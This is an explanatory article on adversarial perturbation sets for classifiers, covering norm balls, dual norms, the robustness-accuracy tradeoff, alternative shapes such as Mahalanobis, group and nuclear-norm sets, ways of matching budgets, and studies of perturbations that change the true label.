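# Adversarial perturbations beyond standard norm balls, and what robustness to them costs in accuracy

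## Perturbation sets, norms and the accuracy cost of robustness

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to a machine learning model's input to cause an error. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to see can turn a confident right answer into a confident wrong one. A model is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct under such changes. Robustness seems to reduce accuracy on unaltered images, where robust classifiers usually make more mistakes than others.

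To measure robustness, we first have to define which changes count as small. The usual way is to specify a perturbation set, the collection of all changes δ that the attacker may add to an input x. The attacker picks the most damaging δ in the set, and the model has to classify x + δ. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) called the right choice of set "a domain specific question" and then used a norm, as nearly everyone does.

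### Norms and their balls

A norm assigns a length to every vector. For p ≥ 1, the ℓp norm of a vector δ is (Σᵢ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and the ℓ∞ norm is its largest absolute entry. The unit ball of a norm contains every vector of length at most 1. Scaling this ball by ε gives the perturbation set {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}, where ε is the attacker's budget.

The effect of a norm ball is easiest to see with a linear classifier, which computes a score w·x from a weight vector w and predicts the class from the score's sign. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. The largest value of w·δ over the unit ball is the dual norm of w, so the most an attacker with budget ε can change the score is ε times the dual norm. The example below compares the three common balls in two dimensions, with w = (3, 4).

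| Norm | Length of δ | Unit ball in the plane | Best move against (3, 4) | Dual norm of (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | square standing on a corner, with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) | (0, 1) | 4 |
| ℓ2 | ordinary Euclidean length | disc of radius 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute change | upright square with corners at (±1, ±1) | (1, 1) | 7 |

The ℓ1 attacker has a single budget for the total change and uses all of it on the most effective coordinate. The ℓ2 attacker spreads the change in proportion to the weights. The ℓ∞ attacker changes every coordinate by the full budget, because changing one doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

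These differences are modest in the plane, but an image has thousands of coordinates. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The customary ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, about 3% of the range. Changing every number by that much gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But an ℓ2 attacker may put the whole 0.5 into a single number, about sixteen times the change the ℓ∞ budget allows. Neither set contains the other, so robustness to one does not automatically imply robustness to the other.

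### Clean, robust and boundary error

The clean error of a classifier is the share of unperturbed inputs that it misclassifies, and clean accuracy is one minus that. The robust error is the share of inputs for which some perturbation in the set, possibly zero, produces a wrong label. Since doing nothing is always allowed, robust error can never be lower than clean error. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave the difference a name:

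robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to move them across it. Robust error is, by definition, the sum of clean error and boundary error. Separating the two is useful because a classifier may have almost no clean error and still have a decision boundary very close to most of the data.

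A two-feature problem shows how this happens. The two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally likely. In class y, the features x₁ and x₂ follow independent normal distributions with mean yμ, where μ = (2, 0.5), and standard deviations 1 and 0.25. Feature x₁ is larger and noisier than x₂, but the two are equally informative because each has its mean two standard deviations from zero. A classifier that used only one of them would err on 2.28% of inputs.

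Using both does much better. Write Σ for the data covariance, the matrix of variances and covariances within each class; here it is diagonal, with entries 1 and 0.0625. The classifier with the least clean error has weights

w = Σ⁻¹μ = (2/1, 0.5/0.0625) = (2, 8).

In class +1, the classifier's score 2x₁ + 8x₂ has mean 4 + 4 = 8 and variance 4 + 4 = 8, so the mean is √8 ≈ 2.83 standard deviations above zero. The clean error is the probability that a normal variable falls more than that far below its mean, which is 0.23%. No other classifier, linear or not, can have a lower clean error on this problem, because the log-odds between the two classes are exactly twice the score.

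The feature with the smaller signal gets four times the weight because of the units. If we measure each feature in its own standard deviations, the two become x₁ and 4x₂, which are equally reliable, so the best classifier gives each a weight of 2. In raw units, the weight on x₂ is then 8. This does not hurt clean accuracy. But a norm ball measures perturbations in raw units, and a raw change of 0.1 moves the score by 0.2 when it falls on x₁ and by 0.8 when it falls on x₂.

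### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that minimise the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the worst loss in the perturbation set Δ:

minimise over θ the average of max over δ ∈ Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ).

In practice the trainer alternates, first searching for the worst δ for each example and then adjusting θ to reduce the loss there. For a linear classifier the dual norm solves the search exactly. A neural network offers no such formula, and the standard substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and, whenever it leaves the perturbation set, returns to the nearest point inside. For an ℓ∞ ball the step is

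xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and "clip" pulls any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used this update with α = 0.15ε and, for its curves of accuracy against budget, 20 steps when the attacker could see the model's gradients. That adds up to a path of 3ε per coordinate, enough to cross the ball from one side to the other.

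PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, so the robust accuracy it gives is an upper bound. In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard and library of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a simple PGD attack on one well-known defended network with 50 test images and got a robust accuracy of 58%. Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the stronger ensemble that the leaderboard uses as its standard, lowered it to 52%.

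### The claim that accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raises clean accuracy when data are scarce, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Such a gain is reasonable to expect because adversarial training, like data augmentation, shows the model extra examples, and hard ones. But the gain shrank as the training set grew, and the adversarially trained models eventually became less accurate on clean inputs than the ordinary ones.

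To explain this, they built a distribution on which the conflict is provable. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 0.95, and its opposite otherwise. There are also d weak features, each normal with variance 1 and mean ηy, where y is the label and η is tiny. Each weak feature alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but their average has standard deviation only 1/√d. If η = 3/√d (0.03 when d = 10,000), a classifier that averages them is right more than 99% of the time.

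An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε = 2η, or 0.06 in that instance, can shift every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong class, which changes its mean to −ηy. The average then favours the wrong class, and the classifier's accuracy drops below 1%. A perturbation of this size barely changes the strong feature, whose values are ±1.

The theorem applies to every classifier, not just the averaging one. A classifier with clean error e has robust accuracy at most e·p/(1 − p). With probability p, an input's strong feature agrees with its label. Once the attacker has flipped the weak features, such an input looks exactly like a natural input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Natural inputs of that kind make up a share 1 − p of the data, so the classifier can misclassify at most a fraction e/(1 − p) of them. It classifies the rest correctly, and therefore misclassifies the attacked inputs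 that look like them. Attacked inputs whose strong feature agrees with their label thus add at most p·e/(1 − p) to robust accuracy. The same amount of clean error on other inputs would add less to robust accuracy, since p exceeds one half, so the cap applies to the total.

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19e, where e is the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. More data would not help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a linear support vector machine and slightly larger η, ordinary training gives over 99% clean and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training finds the classifier with 95% on both.

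This is an existence proof on a distribution constructed for the purpose, and it leaves open whether photographs are similar. The paper's supporting evidence comes from linear classifiers on MNIST, where the ordinary model, unlike the robust one, put weight on weakly correlated pixels. Withholding those pixels from ordinary training also produced a robust model, though its clean accuracy was somewhat lower.

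Zhang and colleagues added a simpler example that I find less convincing as evidence of a real cost.

If the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels, the perfect classifier has no clean error but 100% boundary error, because every point lies within ε of a stripe's edge. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% clean error and no boundary error, so it counts as more robust. But a perturbation that moves a point into the next stripe also changes its true label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) requires an adversarial perturbation to preserve the true label, and under that definition the perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. The conflict in this example arises because the perturbation budget is too large for the data. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues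 is harder to dismiss, because its strong feature still indicates the label after the attack.

Zhang and colleagues also turned their decomposition into a training method, TRADES. Its loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty for any difference between the model's output at x and its output at the worst nearby point. A tuning parameter sets how much clean accuracy to give up for a lower boundary error.

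### Where ℓ∞ robustness stands

Croce and colleagues list these leading models for ℓ∞ attacks in their tables, alongside undefended networks. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Data and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | best defended (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97% |
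| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | undefended (WideResNet-28-10) | 94.78% | 0.00% | 94.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | best defended (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% | 18.94% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | undefended (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.00% | 76.52% |

On CIFAR-10, this is far from the 44.04% robust and 87.14% clean accuracy that RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* lists for an influential adversarially trained network from 2018. Muthukumar and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that progress had plateaued, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranked the same WideResNet-94-16 first on CIFAR-10.

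The ImageNet rows can make robustness appear to preserve or even improve clean accuracy because they compare Swin-L with ResNet-50, a far weaker architecture. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of RobustBench's defended models with that of undefended models of the same or a closely related architecture. The defended models were on average 7.59 points worse on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and 8.52 points worse on ImageNet. More than half of the CIFAR-10 matches were approximate, but the exact ones alone gave a similar gap of 7.92 points. These averages include many early models, so they probably overstate the gap for the current leading models.

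### Two limits of norm balls

All of these figures describe robustness to one shape of perturbation set, and ℓp balls have two limits that more training will not remove.

Standard norm balls ignore which directions matter for the data or the task. Only the ℓ2 ball extends equally far in every direction, but the corners of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls depend only on the coordinate axes. In the two-feature problem, a change of 0.5 is half a standard deviation of x₁ and two standard deviations of x₂, yet all three norms give both changes the same length. Muthukumar and colleagues altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an ℓ∞ length of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and a change of saturation left it a picture of a rose hip, but the fourth change turned it into a picture of something else. A ball large enough to include the blur also includes the change of class, so a classifier that gives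 the same answer over the whole ball must be wrong somewhere inside it. A smaller ball leaves out harmless changes that a model ought to withstand.

Robustness inside the ball may also fail to carry over to changes outside it. When Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy artificial fog, the undefended network had 74.4% accuracy, while three ℓ∞-robust networks had between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which they note helps on average across the benchmark's corruptions.

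Norm balls are also the same at every input. A photograph that a slight alteration would turn into another class gets the same budget as one that would keep its class under any modest alteration. Any single ε is therefore too large for some inputs or too small for others. Ellipsoids and other weighted sets can treat directions differently, but they have the same problem if their weights are the same at every input. Fixing it requires a set that changes with the input.

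## Choosing the shape of the perturbation set

With an ℓp ball, the only number to choose is the budget. Choosing any other shape first requires judging which changes an attacker can make easily. People who work on malware or loan applications usually have some idea of this, but it is harder to judge for photographs. The norms below have a budget and a dual norm, as ℓp norms do, and their balls also have the same shape at every input.

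### Weights and masks

The simplest change is to give each feature its own weight. A weighted ℓp norm is (Σᵢ|cᵢδᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with every cᵢ positive. Its ball of radius ε is the ordinary ℓp ball stretched or squeezed along the coordinate axes, so feature i can move at most ε/cᵢ. The dual norm is (Σᵢ|wᵢ/cᵢ|^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, which divides by the weights.

*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-dimensional example in which the data can tolerate changes of up to 0.5 horizontally and 0.8 vertically. Training against a disc of radius 0.5 leaves the model vulnerable to larger vertical changes. With a radius of 0.8, discs around points of opposite classes overlap horizontally, which lowers clean accuracy. Using separate limits of 0.5 horizontally and 0.8 vertically avoids both problems.

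Real data do not specify how far each feature may move. Erdemir and colleagues tried setting these limits automatically, using either each feature's correlation with the label or its Shapley value, which measures how much it contributes to the model's output. Both methods let more important features move further. This describes an attacker who targets the most important features, which are not necessarily the easiest to alter. Correlation also ignores units. In the two-feature problem, x₁ and x₂ both have a correlation of 0.89 with the label, so the correlation rule gives the plain ℓ2 ball despite their difference in scale. Standardising the features first, as Erdemir and colleagues did, removes that difference.

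An attacker cannot change some features without breaking the malware. Android malware that tracks a phone's location, for example, needs permission to do so. A mask sets δᵢ = 0 for such features. The perturbation set is then a slice of the original ball, and its dual norm is the ℓq norm of w over the remaining features.

For Windows malware, the mask can be limited to a few groups of features. EMBER, a public dataset, describes each file by 2,381 features. The attacks that Erdemir and colleagues collected add bytes to a file without changing what it does, and they affect only the byte histogram, a second histogram of bytes and entropy, and the description of the file's sections. But a mask can miss attacks that weren't considered when it was built. EvadeML, an attack on PDF classifiers, also removes and swaps objects, so a mask that assumed attackers only add content would not cover it.

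### Ellipsoids and the attack matrix

The general form {δ : ‖Ωδ‖p ≤ ε}, where Ω is an invertible matrix, can express that two features tend to move together, which separate weights cannot. This set is an ℓp ball that has been stretched, rotated or sheared. Since w·δ = (Ω⁻ᵀw)·(Ωδ), the dual norm is ‖Ω⁻ᵀw‖q, where Ω⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. Erdemir and colleagues print Ω⁻¹ without the transpose, which makes no difference for a symmetric Ω but is wrong for a triangular one, such as a Cholesky factor.

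With p = 2 the set is an ellipsoid and the norm a Mahalanobis norm. The attack matrix A defines it as

δᵀA⁻¹δ ≤ ε², with A = (ΩᵀΩ)⁻¹.

The ellipsoid extends a distance ε√λ along each eigenvector of A, where λ is the eigenvalue, so the attacker can move farther in directions with larger eigenvalues. The dual norm of w is √(wᵀAw), and the attacker's best perturbation against w is εAw/√(wᵀAw).

A feature that cannot change has a zero row and column in A, and the dual norm formula still works. A zero in Ω has the opposite effect, because a feature that Ω multiplies by zero can move without limit. Erdemir and colleagues write their malware mask as an identity matrix with zeros for the immutable features. Taken literally, their formula would let those features change without limit, though they explain that the perturbations apply only to the mutable ones.

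Papers also differ in whether they define the ball by the matrix or its inverse. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) uses the inverse, so its attack matrix is A. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) bounds √(δᵀΣδ), so its Σ is A⁻¹, and the attacker can hardly move in directions where Σ has a large eigenvalue. One of its theorems nevertheless measures the strength of the attack by wᵀΣw, although the paper's definition implies wᵀΣ⁻¹w. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) and *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) also define the norm with the matrix itself.

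Confusing the two conventions can cause large errors. In the two-feature problem, with A equal to the data covariance Σ, the dual norm of w = (2, 8) is √(4 + 4) = 2.83. If Σ⁻¹ is mistakenly used instead, it is √(4 + 1,024) = 32.1. Readers can check which convention a published formula uses by enlarging one diagonal entry of the matrix and seeing whether the attacker's reach along that feature grows or shrinks.

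### Where the matrix comes from

The obvious candidate for A is the data covariance. Lengths are then in standard deviations rather than raw units, and a joint change that follows the correlations in the data is shorter than one that goes against them. In German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, Erdemir and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the amount of credit and the payment duration. Raising both by one standard deviation has Mahalanobis length 1.11, while raising the amount by one standard deviation and cutting the duration by one has length 2.29. The ℓ2 norm gives 1.41 for both, although a bank is more likely to question a much larger loan over a much shorter term.

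*Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) gives another reason to shape the perturbation set by the covariance. For Gaussian data, the ℓ2 perturbation that lowers the likelihood most, starting from the mean, lies along the direction in which the data vary least. In the two-feature problem, a move of 0.5 from the mean lowers the log-density by 2 in x₂ and by 0.125 in x₁. Every perturbation from the mean to the edge of the covariance ellipsoid lowers the log-density by the same amount, ε²/2.

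Erdemir and colleagues prove a similar link between the Mahalanobis budget and the plausibility of the altered record, again for Gaussian data. Their proof evaluates the density at δ itself, which amounts to assuming that the original record is at the mean. If an applicant's record is already unusual, a change within the same budget can reduce its likelihood much more, though the change can add at most ε to the record's Mahalanobis distance from the mean.

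All this assumes an attacker who wants the perturbed inputs to look typical. The covariance describes how ordinary inputs vary, and an attacker who does not care about blending in can ignore it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes adversarial vulnerability, in a Gaussian model, to a mismatch between the Mahalanobis metric of the data and the ℓ2 metric of the attack. If that is right, setting A = Σ removes the mismatch, so testing only on the covariance ellipsoid may be too easy.

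The choice of covariance for A also matters. The covariance of a whole dataset includes the gap between the classes. In the two-feature problem it is Σ + μμᵀ, which has variances 5 and 0.3125 and covariance 1. The dual norm of (2, 8) rises from 2.83 under Σ to √72 = 8.49, so the attacker can move the score three times as far at the same ε. The perturbation set expands along the line that joins the two class means, and a large enough move along that line changes the true label.

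Using the covariance of a single class avoids this. Erdemir and colleagues tried both versions and argue that, for malware, the covariance of the benign files leads perturbations towards the benign class. But an ellipsoid centred on a malicious file extends equally far towards the benign class and away from it. A better argument is that the benign covariance describes how harmless files differ from one another, and an attacker who wants a file to pass as harmless has reason to stay within those differences. On data from Twitter spam accounts, perturbations from this ellipsoid had an average squared Mahalanobis length of 1.28, against 2.1 for those from an ℓ2 ball. This is weak evidence that the perturbations are realistic, because the ellipsoid directly limits their Mahalanobis length.

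In the spam data, the features of an account include how many users it follows, how many follow it and the ratio of the two. The two counts determine the ratio exactly, but an ellipsoid can capture only the linear part of that relation, whatever matrix defines it.

An expert can build A by hand instead. If the attacker's possible manipulations are vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, and sₖ is how far the attacker can take vₖ, then A is the sum of the matrices sₖ²vₖvₖᵀ. The set then contains only combinations of those manipulations. This suits malware, where padding a file shifts many byte counts at once. But like every norm ball, the set contains −δ whenever it contains δ. Padding only adds bytes, so half of the set consists of changes the attacker cannot make.

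### Groups and patches

In images, a sticker or a smudge changes many neighbouring pixels and leaves the rest alone. Group norms describe this kind of change. Divide the coordinates into groups g, such as square patches, and write δ[g] for the part of δ in group g. The group norm is the sum of the ℓ2 lengths,

‖δ‖ = Σ_g ‖δ[g]‖₂,

and its dual norm is the largest ‖w[g]‖₂. The attacker spends the whole budget on the patch where the weights are largest and spreads it within the patch as an ℓ2 attacker would. The ball contains the ℓ1 ball of the same radius and fits inside the ℓ2 ball. For example, a CIFAR-10 image divides into 64 patches of 4 × 4 pixels, with 48 numbers each. If every weight is 1, the dual norm is 1 for the ℓ1 ball, √48 = 6.9 for the group ball and √3,072 = 55.4 for the ℓ2 ball.

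*Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) added a group-sparsity penalty to attacks on image classifiers, partly because concentrated perturbations are easier to interpret. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also aims for interpretability, grouping colour channels and adjacent pixels to show which regions the classifier relies on. Malware features also come in groups, and a group norm would treat all 256 counts of a byte histogram as one group.

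A stricter version counts groups instead of adding up their lengths. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) defines a group ℓ0 norm as the smallest number of groups that cover the perturbation, where a group may be a row, a column, a patch or some other pattern. Despite the name, this is not a norm, and its perturbation sets are not convex, because the average of two perturbations that each touch one patch may touch two. The count also doesn't limit the size of the changes, so the perturbation set needs a second limit. If the attacker may change k separate groups, each by an ℓ2 length of at most ε, the largest possible change in a linear score is ε times the sum of the k largest values of ‖w[g]‖₂.

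### Low-rank changes

An image channel is a matrix of pixel values, and so is any perturbation of it. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches space along its principal directions, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. A Schatten norm is the ℓp norm of the list of singular values. It is the ordinary ℓ2 norm of the pixels when p = 2, and the nuclear norm, or sum of the singular values, when p = 1.

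The unit nuclear-norm ball is the convex hull of the rank-one matrices with ℓ2 norm at most 1. The dual of the nuclear norm is the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of the weight matrix W. The attacker's best perturbation is εu₁v₁ᵀ, where u₁ and v₁ are the corresponding singular vectors. In general, the dual of the Schatten p-norm is the Schatten q-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Two weight patterns on a 32 × 32 grid show the effect. If every weight is 1, W has rank one, and the nuclear and ℓ2 attackers can both change the score by 32ε. If the weights are 1 along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, W has 32 equal singular values. The ℓ2 attacker can then change the score by 5.7ε, but the nuclear attacker only by ε.

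Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020), in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, proposed the nuclear ball partly because its perturbations tend to look like blur, which a viewer might take for a harmless flaw in the picture. The blur appears in example images, but the norm does not guarantee it, since the ball also contains plain stripes. They also chose it because a low-rank attack is a fair test of a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image by matrix completion. That defence relies on natural images being closer to low rank than ordinary perturbations are. Neither reason applies to credit or spam records, whose features have no natural arrangement in rows and columns.

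Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2021), in *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method*, also combine low rank with groups. Their nuclear group norm adds up the nuclear norms of the patches, which confines the blur to chosen regions, and a weight on each patch sets how far it may change. They suggest smaller weights, which allow larger changes, where pixel values already vary a lot, since people notice changes less there. The dual norm is the largest spectral norm among the patches, with each first divided by its patch's weight if weights are used. Both papers print the nuclear norm in the rule for choosing the patch, but the correct norm there is the spectral norm, since a rank-one step gains only the largest singular value.

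### Several balls at once

A defender who does not know which norm the attacker will use can require robustness to all of them. The perturbation set is then a union of balls, each with its own budget εₖ. The attacker chooses the most damaging ball for each input, so the largest change in a linear score with weights w is the maximum over k of εₖ times the k-th dual norm of w.

The union of several norm balls differs from a single ball only if no ball contains all the others. For an ℓ1 ball of radius ε₁ and an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞ in d dimensions, this means that ε₁ lies between ε∞ and dε∞. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, checked the radii used in their experiments by attacking normally trained models. No adversarial example from the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attack lay in the other norm's ball.

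Such a union is not convex, but a linear classifier that is constant on it is also constant on its convex hull, because the points that receive one label form a half-space, and any half-space that contains the union also contains the hull. The classifier is therefore robust to much larger ℓ2 perturbations than the union alone would guarantee. Croce and Hein derived the radius of the largest ℓ2 ball inside each set. For the union it is √(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1)). For the hull it is √(ε₁ε∞) when ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, and very nearly that when the ratio is large but not whole. On CIFAR-10, with ε∞ = 8/255 and ε₁ = 12, the radius is 0.22 for the union and 0.61 for the hull.

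The customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lies between the two. A linear classifier that is robust to perturbations in both balls is therefore also robust to the usual ℓ2 attack, but for a neural network, robustness to the union alone does not guarantee this, as *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) notes. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so the stronger result holds only within the linear region around the input.

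| Set | Norm of δ | Shape of the ball | Dual norm of w | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ℓp | ‖(c₁δ₁, c₂δ₂, …)‖p | ℓp ball stretched along the axes | ‖(w₁/c₁, w₂/c₂, …)‖q | finds some features easier to alter than others |
| Masked ℓp | ‖δ‖p, with some δᵢ fixed at 0 | flat slice of an ℓp ball | ‖w‖q over the free features | cannot touch certain features |
| General linear | ‖Ωδ‖p | ℓp ball stretched, turned or sheared | ‖Ω⁻ᵀw‖q | alters features in combination |
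| Mahalanobis | √(δᵀA⁻¹δ) | ellipsoid | √(wᵀAw) | follows the correlations in A |
| Group | sum of ‖δ[g]‖₂ | convex hull of one ℓ2 ball per group | largest ‖w[g]‖₂ | concentrates on one patch or block |
| Nuclear | sum of singular values | convex hull of rank-one matrices | largest singular value | makes blur-like or striped changes |
| Schatten p | ℓp norm of singular values | between nuclear and spectral balls | Schatten q-norm | pays for rank to a degree set by p |
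| Nuclear group | sum of nuclear norms of δ[g] | convex hull of rank-one changes to single patches | largest singular value of any w[g] | blurs one region |
| Union | none; δ lies in at least one ball | usually not convex | maximum of εₖ × dual norm k, budgets included | picks the best norm for each input |

### Matching budgets between shapes

A given ε means something different in every row of the table. Kazemi and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image that is already misclassified under their attack at a nuclear-norm radius of 3. That radius is not directly comparable to the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5, because a 32 × 32 matrix with nuclear norm 3 can have any ℓ2 norm from 0.53 to 3, depending on how the total is spread across its singular values. We need a rule for matching budgets before calling one shape more damaging than another.

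The two perturbation sets can be matched by average ℓ2 distortion, by volume, or by their effect on a fixed model. The two-feature problem is small enough to try all three. We compare an ℓ2 disc of radius 0.5 with the covariance ellipse, A = Σ, on two classifiers: 2x₁ + 8x₂, which has the lowest clean error, and the plain sum x₁ + x₂, whose clean error is 0.76%.

The score of the plain sum has mean 2.5 in class +1 and standard deviation 1.03. The disc attacker lowers the score by 0.5 × √2 = 0.71, which leaves the mean 1.74 standard deviations above zero and gives a robust error of 4.1%. An ellipse attacker with budget ε lowers any linear score by exactly ε standard deviations, because the dual norm √(wᵀΣw) is the standard deviation of the score.

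| Perturbation set | ε | Robust error of x₁ + x₂ | Robust error of 2x₁ + 8x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 0.50 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| Ellipse, same area | 1.00 | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Ellipse, same ℓ2 distortion | 0.51 for x₁ + x₂, 0.69 for 2x₁ + 8x₂ | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Ellipse, same damage to x₁ + x₂ | 0.69 | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Ellipse, same damage to 2x₁ + 8x₂ | 1.46 | 16.7% | 8.5% |

The ellipse does almost twice as much damage as the disc to the classifier x₁ + x₂ when the two sets have equal area, but clearly less when they have equal ℓ2 distortion. This classifier is more robust to the disc than the other classifier, but less robust to the ellipse at any common ε.

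Comparing attacks at equal ℓ2 distortion cannot favour the ellipse when the model is linear. The ℓ2 attacker perturbs along w, which changes a linear score more than any other perturbation of the same ℓ2 length. Erdemir and colleagues instead use equal distortion to compare defences. They equalise the average ℓ2 distortion during training and then test every defence on the same outside attacks, which is a reasonable way to keep a defence from scoring better merely because it was trained on larger perturbations.

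Measuring distortion in ℓ2 can also make a structured attack look better than it is. Kazemi and colleagues report that their attacks bring an adversarially trained ImageNet model close to zero accuracy with half the ℓ2 distortion of attacks like PGD. But the PGD attack they used is constrained to an ℓ∞ ball and does not minimise ℓ2 distortion, so its large ℓ2 distortion does not show that it is inefficient.

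Volume does not depend on any model, but in high dimensions it is very sensitive to ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, a 1% increase in ε multiplies the volume of any full-dimensional ball by about 19 trillion. The d-th root of the volume is a better basis for comparison because it grows in proportion to ε. For ellipsoids, matching it means fixing the determinant of A. Masked sets are flat and have zero volume, so volume cannot be used to compare them with a full-dimensional ball.

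Tanner and colleagues normalise the attack matrix so that it determines only the geometry of the attack and ε determines the strength. Another way to do this is to fix the trace of A. This equalises the average of wᵀAw over randomly oriented weight vectors, and therefore the mean squared damage to a random linear classifier. For the covariance ellipse in the example, it gives ε = 0.69. However, trained classifiers do not have random weights, and 2x₁ + 8x₂ puts most of its weight on the feature in which the ellipse is narrow.

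Equal damage is the easiest rule to apply to neural networks because it needs only an attack and a reference model, but the resulting budget depends on the reference. The ellipse's ε is 0.69 with one classifier in the table and 1.46 with the other. Using a model trained to resist one of the shapes would also give that shape a larger budget than using an undefended model. The reference should therefore be a model trained without any of the defences being compared, and the report should name it.

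Sometimes the attacker's limits determine the budget directly. If a malware author can add only so many bytes before a file becomes suspicious, that number fixes the size of the perturbation set, and the set's volume or ℓ2 length no longer matters.

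## Checking that perturbations in the set keep the true label

Even when two perturbation sets have matched budgets, both may be wrong. A set can include changes that alter the true label, leave out changes that preserve it, or do both, as the ℓ∞ balls around the rose hip photograph do.

In the two-feature problem, the classes overlap, so let the true label of a point be the class that is more probable there, which is the sign of 2x₁ + 8x₂. At (2, 0.5), the mean of class +1, the score is 8. Lowering x₁ by 3 keeps the label, but lowering x₂ by 1.2 changes it. Any disc around this point that allows the first change also allows the second. The covariance ellipse with a budget of 3 allows the first, whose Mahalanobis length is 3, and excludes the second, whose length is 4.8. But it also lets the attacker lower x₁ by 2.1 and x₂ by 0.525 together, which changes the label.

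If a perturbation in the set can change the true label, robust error can come from the set instead of the classifier, as with the alternating stripes. The classifier 2x₁ + 8x₂ has 8.5% robust error against the disc of radius 0.5. Nearly all of that error comes from points that the attacker has moved across the true class boundary, where the classifier's new answer is right.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call a distance aligned with the labels if, for every input x, all inputs of x's class are closer to x than any input of another class. They prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself, because one labelled example per class would then be enough to classify every input by nearest neighbour. We therefore can't expect a simple distance formula to remove both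 faults, but we can measure how serious they are.

### Label changes inside ℓp balls

Tramèr and colleagues looked for perturbations inside norm balls that change the true label of MNIST digits. For each of 100 test digits, their program took training images of other digits, shifted and rotated them slightly, and picked the one closest to the original. It then moved the original towards that image as far as the norm budget allowed. For the ℓ0 version, which limits the number of changed pixels, it kept only the clusters of changes that seemed necessary. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

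The program changed the label of 55% of the digits under ℓ0, and its successful attacks altered 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Under ℓ∞, it succeeded on 21% of the digits with a perturbation limit of 0.3 and on 37% with a limit of 0.4. Editing by hand raised these rates to 26% and 88%, so the program's rates understate how many ℓ∞ balls contain a label change.

The next table shows how often two models agreed with the new human label when the program's attack succeeded. Both models have 99% clean accuracy.

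| Attack | Undefended model | Model trained against ℓ∞ at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 80% | 56% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 33% | 0% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 51% | 16% |

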